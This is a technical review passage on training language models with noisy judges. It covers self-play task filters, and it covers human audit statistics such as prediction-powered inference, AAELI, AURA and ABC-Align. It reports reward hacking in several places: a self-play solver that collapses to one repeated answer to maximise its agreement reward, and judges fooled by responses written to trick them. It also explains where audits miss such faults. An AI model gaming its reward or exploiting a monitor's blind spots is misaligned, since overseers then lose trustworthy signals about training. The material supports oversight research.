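Larger models also have trouble spotting their own mistakes. Zhang asked two of them to judge their own programs and measured how often they rated a correct program above a wrong one that had passed the weak tests, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 61.7% and MiMo-v2.5-Pro 63.9%, compared with 89.4% and 78.6% on programs from a 1.5B model. The larger models' mistakes may just be harder to spot. When the two models judged each other's programs, Zhang found no clear evidence that either was worse at judging its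 own.

Xu and colleagues propose learning only from rejections, because acceptances are weak evidence of correctness. Their method makes rejected responses less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. Averaged over five benchmarks, the trained 4B model solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. The advantage nearly vanished on the olympiad problems, where the model checked its own answers. There, the 4B model scored 75.3% against 74.4% for GRPO, and the 8B model scored 76.5% against 77.0%. Using rejections more carefully can't fully compensate for errors the checker misses.

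### Self-play with and without a task filter

In self-play, a checking error can also change which tasks the model gets next. Pu and colleagues studied this with Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The researchers also used a toy language whose programs always return a single integer.

The task filter keeps only programs that run and give the same output twice. The solver's reward depends on either the real output or how many of its 16 answers agree. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver does badly, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. The table shows the solver's final accuracy in the seven configurations tested.

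| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Real output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

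Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language. Python accuracy rose in every run with the filter, whatever the reward, and fell to almost zero in every run without it.

The filter is a form of grounding because it executes the programs. The stable training runs with agreement rewards therefore still relied on outside evidence to choose tasks, so they don't show that a loop can stay stable on self-agreement alone.

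These results also don't show that a filter makes agreement rewards safe in general. The mathematics problems in He and colleagues' experiments all had known answers, yet training with majority voting eventually collapsed, after about 1,000 steps in the most stable case. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps.

The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. With agreement rewards, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps in Python, its reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0. With rewards based on the real output, the problem was programs with no single correct output. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order on each run, so a reasonable prediction can get no reward.

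The toy language rules out that second problem, and solvers trained on it with rewards for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy. The toy-language test had only 150 items, so its standard error is about four points. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the gains of 7 to 10 points with the filter are less certain.

### A grounded proposer that speeds up collapse

Grounding one part of the loop can make the rest fail sooner. In the unfiltered Python runs with agreement rewards, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the real output than when it used the claimed output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think a grounded proposer writes cleaner tasks, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on the same answer.

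Another possible explanation is the reward formula. A grounded proposer receives the most reward when all the solver's answers are wrong, and the solver's agreement reward is highest when all its answers match. A task on which the solver always gives the same wrong answer therefore gives both the maximum reward.

The only evidence for the paradox is a difference in how quickly two Python runs collapsed, and both ended near zero. In the toy language, the solver with the grounded proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. A grounded proposer did no visible harm when the filter was on.

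### How much a filter can leak

Pu and colleagues then made the filter admit each invalid program with a fixed probability, the leak rate, while still admitting every valid one. Both roles used ungrounded rewards.

At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on held-out output-prediction tasks barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20, then fell to 0.004 at 0.40.

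The failure was harder to see in a combined score that included easier and less closely related tasks. At a leak rate of 0.40, this score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below the starting value only at a leak rate of 0.70. The run with no leaks had reached 0.619, so comparing the two runs would have revealed the problem at 0.40, but a developer who only checked that the model was no worse than before training would have missed it.

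If we treat the filter as a checker of tasks, its J is one minus the leak rate, or 0.6 at the point where accuracy collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that self-play needs a J well above zero. Their warning is reasonable and doesn't contradict Rad and colleagues, whose result concerns a checker that scores responses rather than tasks. In the self-play experiment, the solver was rewarded for agreement, which has its own J.

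The leak rate also doesn't by itself determine what share of the tasks entering training are invalid. If half of the proposer's programs are invalid, a leak rate of 0.40 makes 29% of the admitted tasks invalid. If 90% of the programs are invalid, the same leak rate makes 78% of the admitted tasks invalid. In a self-play loop, the proposer's share of invalid programs can drift from 50% to 90% while the filter stays the same.

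Even a leak rate of 0.05 may not be safe. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then switched to a leak rate of 0.05. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a filter that stayed strict. In the earlier test, the same leak rate from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point. Either the timing matters or results vary a lot between runs. Either way, the apparent threshold between 0.20 and 0.40 is only a rough guide.

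A strict filter can also leave too few tasks to train on. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool, and learning stalled once the solver had used up the older ones. Loosening the filter didn't help, because the requirement that tasks suit the solver's ability was more restrictive. The researchers suggest adding tasks from outside the loop instead.

All these results come from one 4B model predicting the output of short programs. A larger model might write invalid programs less often, or find more ways to exploit the ones that get past the check. Running an essay or advice task twice can't establish whether it is worth answering, so a judge would have to filter the tasks, and its mistakes would probably follow patterns that a proposer could learn.

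## Human audits under a limited review budget

A developer needs to measure which errors a noisy judge makes and how often, because these determine whether the judge is still usable for training a model. For essays or medical advice, this requires a *human audit*, in which people review a sample of the judged responses.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 8,000 of 10,000 responses. Reviewers then audit a random 5% of the passes and a random 5% of the fails.

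| Judge's verdict | Responses | Audited | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8,000 | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| Fail | 2,000 | 100 | 5 | 95 |

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the judge's average verdict is 0.80. Its error on an audited response is the human verdict minus its own, which is −1 for a bad pass and +1 for a good fail. Every response had a 1 in 20 chance of an audit, so each error found stands for about 20 in the full set:

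corrected rate = judge's average + (sum of audited errors ÷ audit probability) ÷ number of responses

= 0.80 + (−60 + 5) × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.69

About 69% of the responses are therefore good, with a standard error of 1.5 points. With 500 human labels and no judge, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and reducing it to 1.5 would take about 960 labels. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight papers that apply it to AI evaluation.

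The correction works even if the judge is bad. If a response has a 1 in 20 chance of being audited, it adds 20 times the judge's error on it to the correction when it is audited and nothing when it isn't, so on average it adds the error itself. If a judge passed every response, the uncorrected estimate would be 100%. Random audits would find about 31% of the responses bad, which would bring the estimate down to about 69%.

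A bad judge makes the estimate less precise than a good one would. If the judge passes everything, the standard error is 2.1 points, the same as with no judge. If it decides by coin flip, the standard error is about 3 points, because the judge adds noise that the audits have to remove. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its predictions are less useful.

The same audit gives an estimate of the judge's J. Scaling up the counts gives about 6,900 good responses and 3,100 bad ones. The judge accepts 6,800 of the good responses (98.6%) and 1,200 of the bad ones (38.7%). J, the difference between these rates, is about 0.60, with a standard error of 0.03. That is high enough for the reward to favor good responses, as long as the judge's errors don't follow a pattern that the model can learn.

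### Tests with faulty judges

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, built a method called AAELI on this correction. It uses the outputs of several cheap judges to predict the human label for each response, and it improves the predictions as new labels arrive. In the simplest version, each response contributes

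predicted label + (human label − predicted label) ÷ audit probability

where the second term counts only if a person audited the response. The estimate is the average over all responses.

The audit probability can depend on the judges' outputs and on earlier labels, but not on the human label that the audit would reveal. It also has a fixed minimum, because otherwise an error found in a response with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an audit would count 1,000 times and could dominate the estimate. Gao and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased without assuming that the judges are accurate, well calibrated or independent of one another.

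They simulated 10,000 items with three judges and repeated each test 500 times. The table compares AAELI with ordinary prediction-powered inference, which audits every item with the same probability. Interval widths are in percentage points.

| Audit rate | Human labels (target) | Width, ordinary method | Width, AAELI | AAELI intervals containing the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 94.6% |
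| 10% | 1,000 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 95.6% |
| 15% | 1,500 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 94.8% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 95.4% |

The number of labels affects interval width much more than the choice of method does. Quadrupling the number of labels halved the width, while AAELI's intervals were only 4% to 6% narrower than those of the best competing method.

The team then made the judges worse in three separate tests. In the first, all of them scored too high. In the second, they shared so much noise that the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. In the third, they all misread the same roughly 8% of items. AAELI's intervals kept their nominal 95% coverage in all three tests, and it still needed the fewest human labels.

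AAELI also needed fewer human labels than competing methods on real data. Gao and colleagues used 10,000 user votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with people (about 62% of the time). AAELI needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed 1,100. At the same width, AAELI saved 15% of labels on political articles and 17% on news headlines.

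These intervals are "anytime-valid", so a developer can check them after every label and stop as soon as they are narrow enough. However, they need more labels than an ordinary interval, which is calculated once from a random sample of a size fixed in advance. For an agreement rate of 62%, an ordinary interval of the same width needs only about 360 labels and no judge. A developer who can commit to a sample size beforehand is better off with the ordinary interval.

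### Dividing audits between groups

The standard rule for dividing audits, Neyman allocation, assigns each group audits in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. In the worked example, that means auditing 434 passes and 66 fails instead of 400 and 100. This lowers the standard error only from 1.49 to 1.47 points, which hardly justifies the extra effort.

The rule helps more when some responses are much harder to predict than others. In a simulation of this case, AAELI needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform auditing to reach a width of 6 points. Auditing items the judges were unsure about did about as well as uniform auditing, and auditing items they disagreed on did much worse. The rule depends on uncertainty about the human label, which can be hard to predict even when the judges agree.

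Dividing labels poorly among groups can increase error, relative to a simple random sample, by more than the ideal division reduces it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a knowledge test by the model's stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.6 points with the same number of labels from every group, 2.5 with labels in proportion to group size, and 2.4 with the ideal division. A simple random sample would give about 2.8.

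Choi and colleagues also asked when a judge saves human labels. In their method, people label some correct and some incorrect answers to measure how often the judge accepts each kind, and the judge then grades a large set:

true rate = (judge's pass rate − share of bad responses accepted) ÷ J

Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the measurements. Of 56 pairings of a judge with another model on the knowledge test, only six would save human labels even under ideal conditions, and none would on a second test that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it as the judge would require four times as many human labels as auditing GPT-5.5 directly.

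This result depends on the method, so it is less discouraging than it looks. In the worked example, reaching a standard error of 1.5 points would take about 680 labels with their formula, but 500 with audits of randomly chosen passes and fails. If each verdict group is audited in proportion to its size, a large sample is at least as precise as a simple random sample of the same size. The judge might still be too expensive to run, but in training the developer has already paid for its verdicts.

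### Targeted review

In the worked example, 435 of the 500 audits only confirmed the judge's verdict. If the aim is to fix errors rather than count them, reviewers could focus on responses where the judge is probably wrong.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) does this for judges that choose between two answers. A small network estimates how likely people are to agree with each verdict, partly from human checks on similar comparisons. It sends uncertain cases to reviewers, updates its estimates, and then reverses the verdicts it predicts are wrong. The table shows how often the verdicts on coding questions matched human preferences. The competing methods had human labels for 20% of the comparisons.

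| Judge | Original agreement | With AURA | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 67.2% (101 checks) | 63.2% (590 checks) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 77.7% (279 checks) | 59.2% (1,777 checks) |

The competing methods were weak. If reviewers had replaced the judge's verdicts with their own on a random 20% of the comparisons, agreement over the whole set would have risen to about 71% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for Qwen, better than any competing method. AURA's result with Qwen is still impressive, since its gain of 24 points on 8,884 comparisons is far more than 279 checks could produce directly.

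AURA gets most of its benefit even when the cases for human review are chosen at random. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it gained 3.33 points with targeted checks and 2.80 with random ones. When Zhang and colleagues left the network's encoder untrained, random checks did better, with a gain of 2.59 points against 1.17 for targeted checks. How well the system extends each human verdict to similar cases seems to matter more than which cases humans check.

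*RLTHF* (2025) uses a similar idea to divide labeling between a model and people. A general-purpose model first labels all the comparisons, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores helps identify comparisons that the first model probably mislabeled or that were hard for it, and people label only those. The paper reports quality comparable to full human labeling with most of the human work removed. However, the reward model could learn a consistent bias from the first model's labels, and comparisons affected by that bias might then look easy and never reach a person.

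Reviewers also can't fix every error they find. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the answers most likely to be wrong aren't always the best ones to review. They rank answers by

review value = chance of being wrong × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review

They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest figure possible. But after simulated repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking, because the evidence could correct about 43 of the answers picked by risk, compared with 102 of those picked by review value.

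The gain came mostly from wrong numbers, which are easy to correct from a source table. In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by error type, answers that overstated the scope of a finding were never selected for review. The total severity of the unreviewed errors was also higher than under the risk ranking. The experiment involved no human reviewers, and it didn't measure how many responses each correction could improve. In a training loop, the most valuable errors to review would probably be those that one new rule could fix across thousands of responses.

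### What targeted samples miss

Targeted samples alone can't show how often a judge is wrong. Suppose reviewers check the 500 responses that the judge is least sure about, out of 10,000, and find that it misjudged 200. The 40% error rate in this sample is probably far higher than the judge's overall error rate, because these were the hardest cases. The labels alone show only that the overall rate is somewhere between 2%, if the judge is right about all the other responses, and 97%, if it is wrong about all of them.

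To narrow this range, reviewers also need a random sample from the other 9,500. This matters most for reward hacking, because a judge may give full marks with complete confidence to a response that tricks it. A review queue based on the judge's uncertainty would then skip the responses that training is reinforcing.

Random audits are bad at finding rare faults. If a fault affects 0.1% of responses, an audit of 500 random responses will miss it 61% of the time, and reviewers would need to audit about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault spreads to 1% of responses, an audit of 500 will almost certainly include an example, but the reviewer still has to notice that one odd response is part of a pattern.

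### Human critiques

A reviewer who explains a verdict gives a judge more to learn from than one who only picks the better answer. A judge choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing, so rewarding it for correct choices also reinforces bad reasons. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 60,000 pairs of responses, 12,000 of which came with written human critiques.

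From those critiques, a second model learned to list the key points that a good assessment of a given pair should make. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's explanation. The judge's reward is zero if it picks the wrong response. If it picks the right one, it gets 1 plus a bonus proportional to

2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

An explanation that gets four points right, omits two and gets one wrong scores 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67. The second model can write key points for any pair, so the 12,000 critiques also help train the judge on the 48,000 pairs without critiques.

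Across seven tests of judges, the larger of the two judges trained on critiques averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for a judge rewarded only for correct choices. Li and colleagues then used each judge to train the same 4B model for 100 steps. The model's score on IFEval, which a program grades, rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with the judge trained on critiques and fell to 83.7% with the other judge. The model trained with the critique-trained judge also scored higher on two other benchmarks, which rely on judges.

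This is fairly good evidence that human explanations can improve a reward. But people wrote the critiques before training began, about responses from other models, so nobody was checking what the model being trained had learned to exploit. A run of 100 steps also leaves little time for exploits to develop.

### Four uses of an audit in training

A developer can use audit results in several ways, and each needs a different kind of sample.

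| Use | Responses to audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error | Random, with known probabilities | Doesn't change the reward by itself |
| Retrain the judge | Many kinds of error, random or targeted | The model may find new flaws in the new judge |
| Filter the training data | Those most likely to be bad | Unreviewed errors stay in |
| Stop the run | Fresh random samples at regular intervals | Reacts only after quality has dropped |

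Filtering is the least effective use of each audit label. The 500 audits in the worked example found 60 of an estimated 1,200 bad passes, so deleting those 60 would remove only 5% of the total. To remove more, the developer has to work out what the 60 have in common and delete other responses like them.

Retraining the judge on the human labels can improve its scores on outputs that no one reviewed, but 65 errors give it few examples to generalize from. The developer also needs a separate random sample to evaluate the retrained judge, because it will probably do better on the examples it was trained on than on new ones.

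A stopping rule needs large samples because it compares two uncertain numbers. If each audit has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two audits has a standard error of 2.1 points, so an apparent drop of less than about four points could easily be chance. Repeated checks also raise the risk of at least one false alarm, from 5% for a single check to 40% for ten independent checks. A developer could require a larger drop or take a second sample before stopping.

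A random sample is the best choice for a first audit. It can be the starting point for a stopping rule, and its errors show what to look for in a targeted search.

### How audits age

An audit measures a judge's errors on the responses the model was writing at the time, and training changes those responses. Suppose that 200 steps after the audit in the worked example, the judge passes 95% of responses. If the developer still assumes that 85% of passes and 5% of fails are good, the estimated share of good responses is 81%, an apparent gain of 12 points. But if the model has learned to write bad responses that the judge passes, perhaps only 75% of passes are good. The true share would then be 71.5%, a gain of only 2.5 points. A new audit of 500 responses would easily detect the difference.

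AAELI's guarantees don't cover this situation, because they assume the mix of responses stays the same. The weighting still gives an unbiased estimate for any single batch with random audits. But if a developer pools labels from steps 1 to 200, the result is an average over many versions of the model, most of them out of date.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured how accurate a judge remained during training. The judge gives the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated it once on 1,024 labeled responses from other models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. They compared its probabilities with the answer key on all 25,600 responses from the run.

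The judge's probabilities were off by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The gap between reward and truth stayed stable during the run. The trained model scored 76.8% on MATH-500, up from 72.2%. Training with rewards from the answer key gave almost the same score (76.9%), while random rewards added only 0.65 points.

Calibration was worse when training used only problems that the original model mostly failed. The judge gave answers a 28% chance of being correct on average, but 17% were correct. An audit can therefore become inaccurate when the prompts change, as well as when the model does. Both change at once in a self-play loop, where the proposer keeps looking for harder tasks.

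Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, come closest to building audits into live training. At each step, a trusted source scores the responses to a few of the prompts, and the judge scores the responses to all of them. In simplified form, the update is

judge's update on all prompts + a × (trusted update − judge's update, both on the audited prompts)

This is the correction from the worked example, applied to changes in the model's parameters instead of a pass rate. With a = 1 it removes the judge's bias on average, but a small audit makes the correction noisy. The method therefore chooses a at every step. With many unaudited prompts, the best value is

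a = B² ÷ (B² + S ÷ n)

where B is the size of the judge's bias, n is the number of audited prompts, and S is the variation in the trusted updates that the judge's updates can't predict. If B² is 1 and S is 100, auditing 100 prompts gives a = 0.5 and auditing 900 gives a = 0.9. Because the model keeps changing, the system estimates these quantities again from each new batch.

A value of 0.5 leaves half of the judge's bias in the update. That minimizes the expected error of one step, but the bias can add up over hundreds of steps. Frankel and colleagues propose a variant that removes the remaining bias over time.

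They report better results than earlier methods that combine a few trusted labels with many cheap ones. Their largest GRPO experiment trained a 3B Llama model on grade-school mathematics, where answers are known, so it tests the correction more than live human review. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also corrects for differences between judge and human preferences, but its method trains on comparisons instead of live scores.

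Most of the evidence on human audits concerns fixed outputs. Gao, Choi, Zhang, Park and their respective colleagues all used existing or simulated data. The two experiments that checked a judge during training used mathematics problems, and none of these studies had people review fresh responses throughout a training run. The statistics of a single audit are well established, but how often to repeat audits and whether repeating them prevents reward hacking remain largely untested.

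### Reviewer mistakes and labor

The correction treats human verdicts as the truth. Suppose reviewers misjudge 5% of responses at random, in both directions. The worked example's true rate of 69% would then come out as

0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.05 = 0.671

The estimate is 1.9 points too low, and more audits by the same reviewers wouldn't correct it. If the reviewers' error rates are known, the formula that Choi and colleagues use to correct for judges' errors can also correct for the reviewers' errors: (0.671 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.69.

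Reviewers' mistakes matter most where the judge's errors are rare. In the audit, reviewers approved five of 100 responses that the judge had failed. Reviewers who wrongly approve 5% of bad responses would approve about five even if the judge had been right every time. A developer should have a different reviewer check those five before retraining the judge to be less strict.

Having two people review the same responses reveals some mistakes. If each makes independent errors on 5% of responses, they will disagree on about 9.5%. But if confident writing impresses both reviewers, they will make the same mistakes, and a judge with the same weakness will look accurate. On harder questions, such as TASTE's comparisons of research proposals, disagreement may also reflect a difference of opinion.

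Human labels are also far more expensive than a judge's. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgment and $0.01 for a model's. At those prices, the judge in the worked example costs $100 and the audits cost $2,500. Getting the same precision from human labels alone would cost about $4,800.

Audit results go out of date as training continues, so the developer has to pay for new audits repeatedly. Auditing 500 responses every 50 steps in a 500-step run takes 5,000 labels, which would cost $25,000 and take about 167 hours at two minutes each. With 4,096 responses per step, that covers 0.24% of the run's responses. This is enough to estimate the pass rate, because precision depends mainly on the number of audits rather than their share of the total.

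Reviewers also have to keep up with the training run, because the model keeps changing while they work. One person would need about 17 hours to review each set of 500 responses, and ten people would need less than two. Reviewing ten responses from every step instead would take the same total time and give reviewers an earlier chance to notice a fast-growing fault. They would still need labels from about 50 steps to estimate the error rate reliably.
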